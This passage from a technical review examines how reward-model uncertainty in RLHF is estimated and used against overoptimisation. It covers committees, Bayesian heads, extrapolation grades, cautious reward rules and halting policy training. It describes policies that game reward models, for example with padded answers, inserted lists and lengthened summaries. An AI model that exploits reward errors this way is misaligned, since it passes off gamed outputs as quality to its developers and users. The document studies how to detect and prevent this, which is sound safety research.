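In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained three linear heads together with the language model they shared. In policy training, this committee limited overoptimisation about as well as three separate reward models, and it needed less memory and training time. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that Gleave and Irving's result was weak because summarisation is a narrow task, while the open-ended questions in their own study leave more epistemic uncertainty to detect. Their calibration test does not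 settle whether this explanation is right, because Gleave and Irving's committee was also well calibrated.

### The offset problem

Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so a reward model's scores can be shifted by a different constant for each prompt without changing any predicted preference. Ordinary training does not make these constants the same in two models.

The table shows invented scores from two models for two responses, y and y′, to each of two prompts. The spread is the standard deviation of the two models' scores for the same response.

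| Prompt | Model 1's scores for y and y′ | Model 2's scores for y and y′ | Spread for each response | Chance that y wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 0 | 6 and 5 | 2.5 | 73% in both models |
| B | 0.3 and −0.3 | −0.3 and 0.3 | 0.3 | 65% in model 1, 35% in model 2 |

For prompt A, the models give different scores but rank the responses the same way. For prompt B, they disagree about which response is better, but the spread of their scores is much smaller. A program that halts when the spread exceeds 1 would stop at A and continue at B, although the models disagree about the ranking only at B.

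Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, argue that the uncertainty of a single score is not well defined, because even unlimited comparisons cannot determine the constant added to the scores. This constant does not explain Gleave and Irving's weak result, because they measured disagreement between predicted preference probabilities, in which the constants cancel.

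One remedy is to centre the scores. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty to the training loss for each comparison:

η[r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻)]²

Here y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the other one, and η sets the strength of the penalty. For prompt A, the scores sum to 1 in model 1 and 11 in model 2, so the squared sums are 1 and 121. If the scores in both models shift to 0.5 and −0.5, the penalty and the spread fall to zero, while the predicted preference stays at 73%.

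Centring acts only on training prompts, so the constants may differ again on unfamiliar ones. *RewardUQ* describes centring as a crucial step that developers often overlook, but the best settings found in the study had it turned off for three of the ten starting models in its committee of heads.

The other remedy is to measure uncertainty in the difference between two responses' scores. The program subtracts each model's score for y′ from its score for y, then computes the spread of these differences. For prompt A, both differences are 1, so the spread is zero. For prompt B, they are 0.6 and −0.6, so the spread is 0.6.

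Energies also have an arbitrary zero. Adding 5 eV to every energy leaves the forces unchanged, because a force depends only on the energy's slope. This causes less trouble for a committee of potentials, because all its members learn from the same DFT energies, which set one zero for every arrangement of the same atoms. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't set a zero, so a reward model can add a different constant to the rewards for each prompt. A force can also be computed from a single configuration, while a difference in reward requires two responses. A program that monitors single responses therefore needs a reference, such as the starting model's answer to the same prompt.

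The offset disappears if people rate each response on a numerical scale. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train one model on numerical rewards to predict several quantiles of the reward for each response. They then apply a form of conformal prediction and use the width of the resulting interval as the uncertainty. If raters disagree about a response, its interval should stay wide no matter how many ratings the model was trained on, so the width mixes label noise with epistemic uncertainty. As with other conformal intervals, the coverage guarantee no longer holds once training changes the policy's responses.

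### A Bayesian linear head

A linear reward head computes the score as r = θᵀ**z**, where **z** is the embedding and θ is a list of weights. A Bayesian version treats θ as uncertain and approximates its distribution after training by a normal distribution. The standard deviation of the score is then

u = √(**z**ᵀH⁻¹**z**), with H = λI + Σ w(**z**⁺ − **z**⁻)(**z**⁺ − **z**⁻)ᵀ

The sum runs over the training comparisons, **z**⁺ and **z**⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses, and λ comes from the assumed distribution of θ before training. Like FLARE's variance, the uncertainty u is large in directions that the training data do not cover. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) notes that computing u takes one pass through the network and a matrix–vector product, whereas a committee of full models needs one pass per member.

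The weight w is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that the preferred response wins. It is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so an even comparison contributes about 25 times as much information as a 99% one. The weights change whenever θ changes, so the whole sum has to be recomputed. *RewardUQ* leaves out the weights so that a program can update H one comparison at a time.

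The offset problem can return here, because *RewardUQ* builds H from differences between responses but evaluates the uncertainty at a single response. Suppose **z** contains two numbers, one that depends only on the prompt and one that varies between responses. There are 300 training comparisons, the second number differs by 1 in each, λ = 0.1, and the comparisons are unweighted. The first number cancels in every comparison, so the diagonal entries of H are 0.1 for the first number and 300.1 for the second.

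Two responses to a new prompt have embeddings (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). The standard deviation of each score is √(1/0.1 + 0.25/300.1), or about 3.16. The standard deviation of their difference is √(1/300.1), or about 0.06. Nearly all the uncertainty in each score is about the prompt's constant, which does not affect preferences. Further comparisons would not reduce this uncertainty. Real embeddings do not separate the constant from the rest this cleanly, so the effect may be smaller in practice. Using **z** − **z**′ in the formula, where **z**′ is the other response's embedding, avoids the problem.

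A Bayesian head also leaves out uncertainty in the embedding, because it covers only the final layer. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, instead track uncertainty along a few directions in the space of all the network's parameters, and update it after each comparison. Their method ran faster than committees and dropout (which switches off random parts of a network) and was calibrated at least as well. Their experiments used simulated control tasks, not language models.

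### A Gaussian process on pairs of responses

Xu and colleagues avoid the offset by training a pairwise model, which reads a prompt and two responses together and predicts the difference in reward. Their method adapts a technique called the spectral-normalized Gaussian process:

1. Take the network's final hidden state for the whole input.
2. Convert it into a list of features **φ** with fixed random weights and cosines, which approximates a Gaussian process.
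3. Compute a raw difference g as a weighted sum of the features.
4. Compute the uncertainty u = √(1 + λ**φ**ᵀΣ**φ**), where λ is a scaling factor and the matrix Σ becomes smaller in directions that the training pairs cover.
5. Divide g by u to get the predicted difference in reward.

Dividing by u makes uncertain predictions less extreme. If g is 2, the predicted probability that the better-scoring response wins is 88% when u is 1 and 73% when u is 2. The method also limits how far some layers can stretch their inputs, to help distances between hidden states reflect how much the inputs differ.

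This estimator is the most similar to FLARE's. Its features are cosines, so u has a fixed maximum, as FLARE's variance does, and cannot measure how large an error is far from the training data.

Xu and colleagues found that the model's uncertainty was higher on two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, than on their training dataset. Within each benchmark, the model's accuracy fell as its uncertainty rose. They use the uncertainty to decide when to consult a stronger language model. However, a pairwise model needs 28 evaluations to compare every pair among 8 responses, while a standard reward model needs 8.

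### An extrapolation grade for comparisons

A linear reward head has the same form as the potentials for which Podryabinkin and Shapeev designed the extrapolation grade γ, with the embedding in place of the basis functions. Taking the feature difference **δ** = **z** − **z**′ between two responses to the same prompt removes the offset, and the head then predicts a reward difference of θᵀ**δ**.

If the embedding has m features, select m training comparisons and write their feature differences as the rows of a square matrix A. These rows must be linearly independent, and features that depend only on the prompt have to go first, because their columns would be zero. For a new comparison,

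C = **δ**ᵀA⁻¹ and γ = max |C_k|

As with potentials, C contains the weights of the selected comparisons in the new prediction. When γ is above 1, an error in one of those comparisons can grow in the prediction.

The link to the Bayesian head is a short derivation, not a published result about reward models. Use only the selected comparisons, without weights and with λ = 0, so that H = AᵀA. The variance of the predicted difference is then the same sum of squares as for a linear potential:

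s² = **δ**ᵀ(AᵀA)⁻¹**δ** = C₁² + C₂² + … + C_m²

This sum is at least as large as its largest term, γ², and at most m times as large. Therefore

γ ≤ s ≤ √m · γ

Suppose the embedding has two features, and the selected comparisons have feature differences of (2, 0) and (1, 1). A new comparison with a difference of (6, 1) equals 2.5 times the first plus the second, so C is (2.5, 1). The new comparison's grade γ is 2.5, and s is √7.25, or 2.69, which lies between 2.5 and √2 × 2.5 = 3.54. If the predicted difference for the first comparison is off by 0.2, the new prediction is off by 0.5.

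For a language model, γ and s can differ greatly. With 1,024 features, √m is 32, so a comparison with γ = 0.5 could have any s from 0.5 to 16. It would count as interpolation under γ, even though many small weights could add up to a large variance. Including the rest of the training comparisons, or a positive λ, can only lower s, so the upper limit still holds but s may fall below γ. But the Bradley–Terry weights never exceed 0.25, so applying them to the selected comparisons at least doubles s.

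Statisticians already use this kind of variance, called leverage, to detect extrapolation in linear models. *A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles* (2022) gives a common rule, which flags a new point if its leverage exceeds the largest leverage in the training data.

No published work appears to test γ as an alarm for a reward model. The closest work uses the same idea of maximising a determinant to choose which comparisons people should label. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies it to the features before a reward model's final layer, and its criterion favours comparisons with varied embeddings and no obvious winner. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) selects annotators as well as comparisons, and notes that designs without the Bradley–Terry weights are not guaranteed to be optimal. These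 methods choose training data, whereas an alarm would have to detect unfamiliar responses as the policy changes.

The results for potentials suggest that the choice of features would matter a lot. When Lysogorskiy and colleagues computed γ from the last hidden layer, its rank correlation with force errors was 0.08 on familiar data and 0.38 on unfamiliar data. With a richer description of each atom and separate clusters, the correlations rose to 0.28 and 0.51. A language model's embedding is much larger than the last hidden layer in those potentials, so it may lose less information. But reward models are trained on a mixture of chat, code and safety prompts, so γ could miss gaps between these groups, as it did for potentials with mixed training sets.

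### How the estimators compare

*RewardUQ* compared four estimators under the same conditions. The last column gives the closest method for potentials.

| Estimator | Setting | Largest starting model (parameters) | Closest method for potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee of heads | 20 small networks on a fixed embedding | 32 billion | Several output layers on one network |
| Committee of adapters | 8 LoRA adapters of rank 16 | 4 billion | Committee that shares most of its network |
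| Dropout | 20 random masks on one fine-tuned model | 4 billion | Dropout committee |
| Bayesian linear head | One linear layer on a fixed embedding | 32 billion | Gaussian-process variance |

The training comparisons came from UltraFeedback (about 62,000), Skywork (77,000) and Tulu 3 (273,000). Some runs started from general Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Others started from Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. All the final tests used RewardBench.

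Each estimator gives a score and an interval around it. *RewardUQ* counts a prediction as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. If a is the share of all predictions that are correct, t the share that are confident and correct, and f the share that are confident and wrong, the main ranking score is

t/[a + 0.2(1 − a)] − f/[(1 − a) + 0.2a]

For a model with a = 80%, t = 40% and f = 4%, the score is 0.48 − 0.11, or about 0.37. The model is right in 91% of its confident predictions, so its uncertainty is informative. Yet a model with the same accuracy that expresses no uncertainty would score slightly higher, at 0.95 − 0.56, or about 0.40. The ranking score therefore does not show which estimator would make the best alarm. *RewardUQ* partly guards against this by excluding poorly calibrated settings before choosing the best ones.

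The Bayesian head scored highest in most settings but did worse than the committee of heads when trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the choice of estimator. Both estimators with a fixed embedding did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model. When they started from a general language model, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which can adjust the network to the task.

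The ranking score improved less and less as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. Calibration was similar across the estimators, with expected calibration errors typically below 0.10. One exception was the committee of heads, whose intervals became much less reliable on the general 32-billion-parameter model.

These results make Gleave and Irving's negative finding less general than it first appeared. Developers can now start from models trained on far more preference data and use alternatives to a committee of near-identical copies. But *RewardUQ* did not repeat the test with known preference probabilities. RewardBench gives only the winner of each pair, so it cannot show directly how well the uncertainty tracks the error in a predicted probability.

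*RewardUQ* also trained no policy against its reward models, because it aimed to measure the uncertainty estimates separately from the effects of reinforcement learning. The benchmark's responses were fixed in advance, while a policy in training keeps producing new ones and favours those with high scores.

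## Lowering or discarding uncertain rewards

The mildest way to handle an uncertain reward is to continue training but rely less on the score. The program can lower the score, shrink its effect on the policy, or drop the response from the update. None of these options requires a new label.

The simulations of Imbalzano and colleagues can fall back on a crude but stable baseline potential when forces are uncertain. Policy training has no comparable fallback, so developers have to decide what to do with an uncertain score.

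### Rules for a committee's scores

Suppose a committee of K reward models gives a response the scores r₁ to r_K, centred so that arbitrary offsets do not add to the spread. The simplest combined score is the mean, μ. It offers little protection, because one member's inflated score raises the mean and the policy can exploit that member's error. Coste and colleagues tested two more cautious rules:

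- lowest score: min(r₁, …, r_K)
- variance penalty: μ − λσ²

Here σ² is the variance of the members' scores and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Using the lowest score requires no tuning, and it avoids overestimating a response as long as at least one member does not overestimate it. A third option, filtering, keeps μ if σ is below a threshold and otherwise drops the response.

In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) subtract a multiple of σ − σ̄ from each response's score, where σ̄ is the average spread over the responses seen so far. A response with typical uncertainty keeps its score, and an unusually certain one gains a little. They combine this with the KL penalty, which can be weak for bad responses. If the policy is half as likely as the starting model to produce a response, the KL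 term raises that response's reward by 0.69β instead of lowering it.

### One formula for the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives these rules from a single formula. Imagine an adversary who can give the committee members unequal weights q₁ to q_K, which add up to 1. The adversary wants the weighted average score to be as low as possible, but pays β times the KL divergence from equal weights. The cautious reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

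r̃ = min over q of [Σ q_i r_i + β Σ q_i log(K q_i)]

Setting the derivatives to zero, with the weights adding up to 1, gives q_i = e^(−r_i/β)/(KZ), where Z is the average of e^(−r/β) over the members. It follows that log(K q_i) = −r_i/β − log Z. When this goes back into the total, the terms with r_i cancel and only −β log Z remains:

r̃ = −β log E[e^(−r/β)]

Here E is the average over the members, or over any other distribution of possible rewards. The size of β determines which rule results:

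- As β grows without limit, moving the weights becomes too expensive for the adversary, and r̃ approaches the mean.
- For large but finite β, e^(−r/β) is close to 1 − r/β + r²/(2β²). Taking the logarithm and keeping terms of the same order gives r̃ ≈ μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). If the rewards have a normal distribution, this is exact.
- As β approaches zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score. The formula always gives a value between the lowest score and that score plus β log K, so r̃ approaches the minimum.

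Suppose four members all score response A at 3, but score response B at 6, 5, 4 and −1. With β = 1, the average of e^(−r) for B is (0.002 + 0.007 + 0.018 + 2.718)/4 = 0.686, so r̃ = −log 0.686 = 0.38. The fourth member's score accounts for 99% of the sum. The table adds an answer padded with filler, which all four members score at 6.

| Rule | A (3, 3, 3, 3) | B (6, 5, 4, −1) | Padded (6, 6, 6, 6) |
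|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Formula, β = 10 | 3 | 3.11 | 6 |
| Formula, β = 1 | 3 | 0.38 | 6 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | 3 | −0.13 | 6 |
| Lowest score | 3 | −1 | 6 |
| Filter, spread above 1 | 3 | dropped | 6 |

B ranks above A under the mean, but the formula reverses that order once β is below about 8. The padded answer ranks first under every rule because its scores have no spread to penalise.

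The variance penalty can produce a score lower than any committee member's. The table divides the sum of squares by K, as Coste and colleagues do. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* divides by K − 1, which gives B a penalised score of −1.33, below its lowest score of −1. No weighted average of the members' scores could be that low. The paper still recommends the variance penalty for small committees, because a few scores provide little information about the rest of the distribution. With five members, even the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71%.

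The paper also suggests using the same β for the adversary and for the policy's KL penalty, which would leave no λ to tune. It notes that the two can differ, and in practice the difference matters a lot. At β = 0.01, a KL penalty that Coste and colleagues used, λ would be 50, but they used a λ of 0.5 for best-of-n sampling and 0.1 in a policy-training run. For a committee of five, the exact formula at β = 0.01 would give a value within 0.02 of the lowest score. The paper is purely theoretical, so it does not show whether so much caution would help.

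A Bayesian argument in the same paper leads to β log E[e^(r/β)], which raises uncertain rewards and gives B a score of 5.02 at β = 1. The cautious version, which lowers uncertain rewards, follows only from the assumption that the reward model's errors will work against the developer.

### Committees in policy training

Coste and colleagues used the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, in which a large reward model, here with 7 billion parameters, takes the place of human raters. Each committee had five members, which trained on the same comparisons but started with different random output layers and saw the data in different orders. In the main experiments, each member had 44 million parameters and the policy had 1.4 billion.

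In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, using the lowest score from a committee of reward models or penalising the variance among its scores led to no overoptimisation, even with 25% of the labels flipped. Using the mean score did lead to overoptimisation when labels were flipped. Compared with the average single reward model, the committees improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% when 25% were flipped.

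In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it on their own. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed, prevented it with no notable loss of quality. The rules may have helped by limiting disagreement among the ensemble members. With noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores rose about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised their mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty.

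Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using human comparisons. They also trained each policy roughly to convergence, which gave it more opportunity to find the reward model's errors. Each committee had five reward models, which differed either in pretraining or only in fine-tuning. For summaries of Reddit posts, they used best-of-n sampling and a larger reward model to measure how often the selected summary beat one from the starting model.

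| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Mean of five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five with different pretraining | 90.0% |

The choice of rule mattered less than the choice of members. Taking the mean was usually the best or nearly the best option. Taking the lowest score did worse overall, perhaps partly because it uses only one member's score.

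In reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's score still fell in some runs as training continued. This was most common with single reward models and rarest with committees whose members had different pretraining, where it happened only with the smallest members. The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the committees, so it could share their errors. A second judge, a general language model not trained on those comparisons, detected more reward hacking.

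Eisenstein and colleagues also found real examples similar to the padded answer. In one dataset, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses contained lists, so the comparisons provided little evidence that lists were better. The committee members nevertheless extrapolated in the same direction, and after training against the committee, roughly 50% of responses contained lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied twice as much text from the post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Policies trained against the individual members changed in similar ways, so the committee's disagreement could not reveal the problem.

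### A penalty for unfamiliar responses

A measure of unfamiliarity can flag a response even when every reward model likes it. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, built such a penalty for best-of-n sampling. They trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the language model. Its predictions tend to be worse on unusual responses, so they subtract the prediction error from the reward:

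score = r − λ‖P − T‖²

Here T is the list of the reward model's features, and P is the small network's prediction of T. Yu and colleagues first put the reward and the error on the same scale.

They tested this on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with up to 512 responses per problem. They trained the small network only on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, but also tested it on harder math and on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. The table gives the share of correct answers when selecting from 512 responses.

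| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |
| Reward minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, accuracy with the reward alone reached 79.3%, then fell by about 8 percentage points as more responses were drawn. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and fell by only 1.5 points. But on the two harder sets, ignoring the reward and picking the most ordinary response worked best. These results show that the reward model was misleading on the harder sets, but not that the penalty corrected its scores.

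Even on GSM8K, most of the benefit came when the penalty had more weight than the reward. Accuracy was 71.2% with no penalty, 72.5% with a penalty weight of 0.2, 81.0% with 0.8, and 79.8% with the penalty alone. The features also mattered, since accuracy at 512 responses never exceeded 74.9% when the small network learned to predict the output of a random network instead. A more powerful predictor did not help, because it also predicted the features of unfamiliar responses well.

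In one example, a long, wrong solution without the required final line ranked first of 1,000 by reward and 996th after the penalty. In another, a short, correct solution rose from 976th to first. The penalty can catch a padded answer that a committee would miss, although some of the gain may come from favouring the required format. Yu and colleagues trained the small network on the language model's own responses, not on the responses that people had rated, so its signal measures departure from the model's usual output. The signal could miss an ordinary-looking response with a wrong score.

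### What the policy learns from a penalty or an omission

Many reinforcement learning algorithms raise or lower a response's probability by an amount that depends on its advantage, which is its score minus the average score of several responses to the same prompt. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. A response with an advantage of zero contributes nothing to the update.

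Suppose four responses score 2, 3, 4 and 7, and the 7 is doubtful.

| Treatment of the doubtful response | Advantages of the four responses |
|---|---|
| None | −2, −1, 0, +3 |
| Lower its score by 2 | −1.5, −0.5, +0.5, +1.5 |
| Lower its score by 5 | −0.75, +0.25, +1.25, −0.75 |
| Drop it, then compute the average | −1, 0, +1, none |
| Compute the average, then drop it | −2, −1, 0, none |

With the small penalty, training still reinforces the doubtful response, but less strongly. The large penalty trains the policy to avoid the response, even though no one knows whether it is bad. Dropping the response avoids both effects, but then the policy gets no direct signal to stop producing such responses, so they can keep appearing and using computing time. Their probability may still shift as training changes other responses, or because of the KL penalty.

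The last two rows differ because the doubtful 7 raises the average. If the program drops the response that scored 7 only after computing the average, the good response that scored 4 gets no credit.

Pan and colleagues propose a gradual version of dropping for GRPO, an algorithm that also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. They turn the width of each response's conformal interval into a noise variance n_i² and use the advantage

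[s²/(s² + n_i²)] · (r_i − μ)/s

Here μ is the group's average score, and s² is the variance of its scores minus the average noise variance. The fraction is close to zero when the interval is wide, and it has the same form as the weight Imbalzano and colleagues give to a learned correction.

Pan and colleagues give the example of a request for a brief, practical tip. In a group of four answers with an average score of 9, a padded answer scores 20 and a good short answer scores 8. Standard GRPO gives the padded answer an advantage of +1.66 and the good one −0.15. They expect their method to reduce the padded answer's advantage to almost zero.

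However, their formula still uses the unweighted average of 9, so the good answer's advantage stays negative. If the noise variance is 100 for the padded answer and 1 for each of the others, the padded answer's advantage is about +0.40 and the good answer's is about −0.22, which is lower than under standard GRPO. If the padded answer's noise variance is 400, the average noise variance exceeds the variance of the scores, s² falls to a tiny constant, and the group has almost no effect on training. Dropping the padded answer before computing the average would lower the average to 5.3 and give the good answer a positive advantage.

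Pan and colleagues tested how well their intervals identify reliable scores. For each method, they kept the half of responses with the lowest uncertainty and measured the squared error of the predicted rewards.

| Dataset | Random half, no uncertainty estimate | Committee | Best competing method | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.611 | 0.433 | 0.396 | 0.387 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.481 | 0.473 | 0.403 | 0.383 |
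| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.173 | 0.110 | 0.042 | 0.013 |

The improvement over the best competitor is small on the first two datasets and large on the third. Each method made its own reward predictions, so a lower error may come from better predictions as well as better uncertainty estimates. According to the abstract, the method reduces reward hacking, but the reported experiments include no policy training, which the paper leaves to future work.

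### Discounted rewards in small environments

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, did train policies on discounted rewards, but in grid worlds and robot simulations instead of language models. In the grid world, the agent receives 10 for reaching a goal and 4 for each visit to a trap, and pays 0.1 per step. The true objective penalises the traps. The agent chooses actions by

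μ/[1 + λ(0.5σ_m + 0.5σ_h)]

where μ is the average of five estimates of an action's value, σ_m is their spread, and σ_h is the spread among three simulated annotators. With λ = 2 and both spreads equal to 1, a value of 4 falls to 1.33.

On a 10 × 10 grid with three traps, a standard agent made about 4,290 trap visits in the last 100 episodes. With discounting, the number fell to 274, a 93.6% reduction. Three other algorithms that restrain learning in more general ways made between 4,301 and 4,367 visits, so they did not help.

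A test on a smaller grid separated the effect of measuring uncertainty from the effect of acting on it. The standard agent made 16.2 trap visits. When the program measured the spread of the value estimates and the annotators' spread but didn't use them to discount rewards, the count was 13.5. Discounting by the spread of the value estimates alone reduced it to 4, discounting by the annotators' spread alone reduced it to 9, and discounting by both reduced it to about zero.

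These results show that discounting works when uncertainty is high where the rewards are wrong, but the experiment largely guaranteed this condition because Singha programmed the annotators to disagree about the traps. One gave stable and accurate ratings, another rated the traps as mildly appealing, and the third rated them erratically. Eisenstein and colleagues tested reward models that made the same mistakes as each other, which discounting by disagreement would not have corrected.

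An agent can also avoid traps without completing the task. On the smaller grid, discounting improved the true return from −19.8 to −4.0, but an agent that wandered for all 40 steps without reaching the goal or the trap would also score −4.0. The observed return of 9.1 suggests that the agent did reach the goal, so the published figures conflict. On the larger grid, 2.7 trap visits per episode add about 11 to the reward and 80 steps subtract 8. The reported average reward was only 1.2, so the agent probably did not regularly collect the reward of 10 at the goal.

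The robot simulations are hard to interpret for a similar reason. In one walking task, the discounted agent stayed near a return of 110, while the standard agents reached about 350. Singha attributes the higher returns to exploitation of the simulator, because a reference policy trained to walk smoothly averaged about 108. But the discounted agent's return could also be low because discounting slowed useful learning.

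Dividing by uncertainty causes a further problem with reward models because it lowers positive scores but raises negative ones. For example, a score of −4 divided by 2 becomes −2. Comparisons do not determine where a reward model's zero lies, so adding a constant to all the scores could turn the discount into a bonus. The variance penalty does not have this problem.

### Good responses that caution suppresses

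In the four-member example, if each member is equally likely to be right about B, then B's expected quality is 3.5, and choosing A instead loses 0.5 on average. Such caution is worthwhile only if high scores are wrong more often than the committee's average implies. This is more likely after long optimisation, which searches for high scores, than at the start of training.

A penalty can also lower the scores of familiar responses on which the reward model is accurate. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* by penalising only what is outside the reward model's training data. They estimate which tokens (words or parts of words) could come next in that data. They give tokens with zero estimated probability the lowest possible value and let the others keep their normal value.

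Their measurements support treating the two groups differently. The reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.9% of pairs when the policy's response contained only supported tokens, but on 58.1% when it contained an unsupported one. The second figure is not far above chance, so the scores for unsupported responses are not very informative. However, these responses are not necessarily low quality, and a good answer with an unusual but correct term would receive the same treatment as nonsense.

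Taking the worst case separately for every response can also be too pessimistic. Suppose two reward models score response C to one prompt and response D to another. The first model gives C a 4 and D a 0, and the second gives C a 0 and D a 4. Each prompt also has a safe response that both models score at 1. Choosing the response with the highest worst-case score means choosing the safe response both times, for an average of 1, while choosing C and D would average 2 whichever model is right.

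In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) search for the plausible reward function that is worst for the policy as a whole. They also subtract the score of acceptable reference responses, so the policy is judged by how much it improves on them. In their human-assisted evaluations on dialogue and summaries, the method did better than both standard training and earlier uncertainty penalties.

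None of these methods reduces the reward model's uncertainty. Without new labels, a rule that lowers or discards uncertain rewards keeps suppressing good responses that differ from the reward model's training data.

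## Halting policy training and asking for new labels

Only new labels can show whether an uncertain response is good, and they help most if they arrive before the policy has learned from a wrong score. A simulation program gets its labels in time by stopping to run DFT and refit the potential before the atoms move again. Researchers have tried most parts of this loop in policy training, though usually one at a time.

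### What a halt can stop

An alarm during policy training can stop more or less of the process:

| What stops | What continues |
|---|---|
| Use of one score | The policy learns from the other responses to the same prompt |
| Use of all the responses to one prompt | The policy learns from the other prompts in the batch |
| One episode, such as a robot's walk or a series of tool calls | Other episodes and later updates |
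| The whole run | Nothing, until the developer resumes from the current policy or an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy) |

Halting a simulation corresponds to halting policy training. Each version of the policy depends on the scores given to the previous version's responses, just as each configuration of atoms depends on the forces predicted for the previous one. If the program only discards a doubtful score, the policy still changes, and its next responses may be even less like the reward model's training data.

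Halting policy training is most like halting a molecular simulation when the program stops after scoring a batch but before updating the policy, because the doubtful scores then don't affect the policy. If the warning comes several updates late, the developer also has to return to an earlier checkpoint.

A policy training run needs a different halting rule from a simulation. GPUMD stops when the largest extrapolation grade in a configuration crosses a limit. Suppose a training step produces 1,024 responses, and 1% of ordinary responses exceed an uncertainty limit by chance. If a single response above the limit stopped the run, it would halt at nearly every step, because only about one step in 30,000 would have no such response. If the run halts only when more than 20 of the 1,024 responses exceed the limit, about one ordinary step in 500 triggers a false alarm. The true rate would be higher,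 because responses to the same prompt tend to be uncertain together.

### A halt state for single episodes

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) used an earlier form of halting in *MOReL*, where they trained simulated walking robots from recorded data, without letting them gather new experience. They fitted a committee of four networks to predict a robot's next state from its current state and action, then trained the policy on predicted episodes. A policy can exploit errors in these predictions, much as it can exploit errors in a reward model.

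The alarm is the largest distance between any two members' predictions. When this distance exceeds a threshold, the predicted episode enters a state called HALT, which it cannot leave, and receives a reward of −κ at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, which makes each step count 1% less than the one before, the rewards in HALT add up to −100κ.

The robots' performance improved steadily with the halt state. Training without it also reached good scores, but performance on three of the four robots could fall quickly after a few hundred updates. MOReL had the best average score in 12 of 20 tests, compared with 5 for the next best method.

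Kidambi and colleagues also proved a limit on how far a policy's predicted value can exceed its true value. The part of this limit that comes from errors in the predicted next state is

2γRα/(1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor, R is the largest reward per step, and α is the largest prediction error, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the region that counts as known. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and α = 0.01, the limit is 198, but no policy can earn more than 100. So the guarantee is informative only if the predictions are extremely accurate, and agreement within a committee does not prove that they are.

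In MOReL, Kidambi and colleagues assumed that the reward was known and the effects of actions were uncertain. When a language model writes an answer, the effects of its actions are known, because each new word is added to the text, but the reward is uncertain. The committee would therefore have to measure disagreement about rewards. MOReL also collects no new data. Its policy learns to avoid unfamiliar states, whereas a simulation program halts to get new data on unfamiliar configurations.

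Later work changed some of these assumptions. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyses a version of MOReL that also learns the reward. It contrasts MOReL's sharp boundary with the penalty that MOPO, a similar method, subtracts from the reward. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends episodes at the boundary with a reward of zero instead of −κ. A reward of zero discourages a policy from reaching the boundary only if continuing would earn a positive total. The zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so a language-model version would have to set the end state's value relative to a reference answer.

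### Stopping a run before true quality falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a rule for stopping the whole training run. They worked with small environments, such as grids, in which a policy can be written as a list of how often it takes each action in each state. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights give each reward a direction in the same space, so there is an angle between the learned reward and the true reward.

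Training first moves the policy in the direction of the learned reward, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two rewards is below 90°. Eventually the policy reaches a boundary, because it cannot take an action more than 100% of the time, and it has to turn. Later turns take it further from the original direction, and the true reward may start to fall.

Suppose the angle between the two rewards is at most θ. The true reward cannot fall as long as the policy moves within 90° − θ of the learned reward's direction. Training should therefore stop when

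gain in learned reward / distance moved < sin θ × (largest possible gain per unit of distance)

With θ = 30°, training stops once the gain per unit of distance drops below half its maximum. This condition follows the theorem; the pseudocode reverses the inequality.

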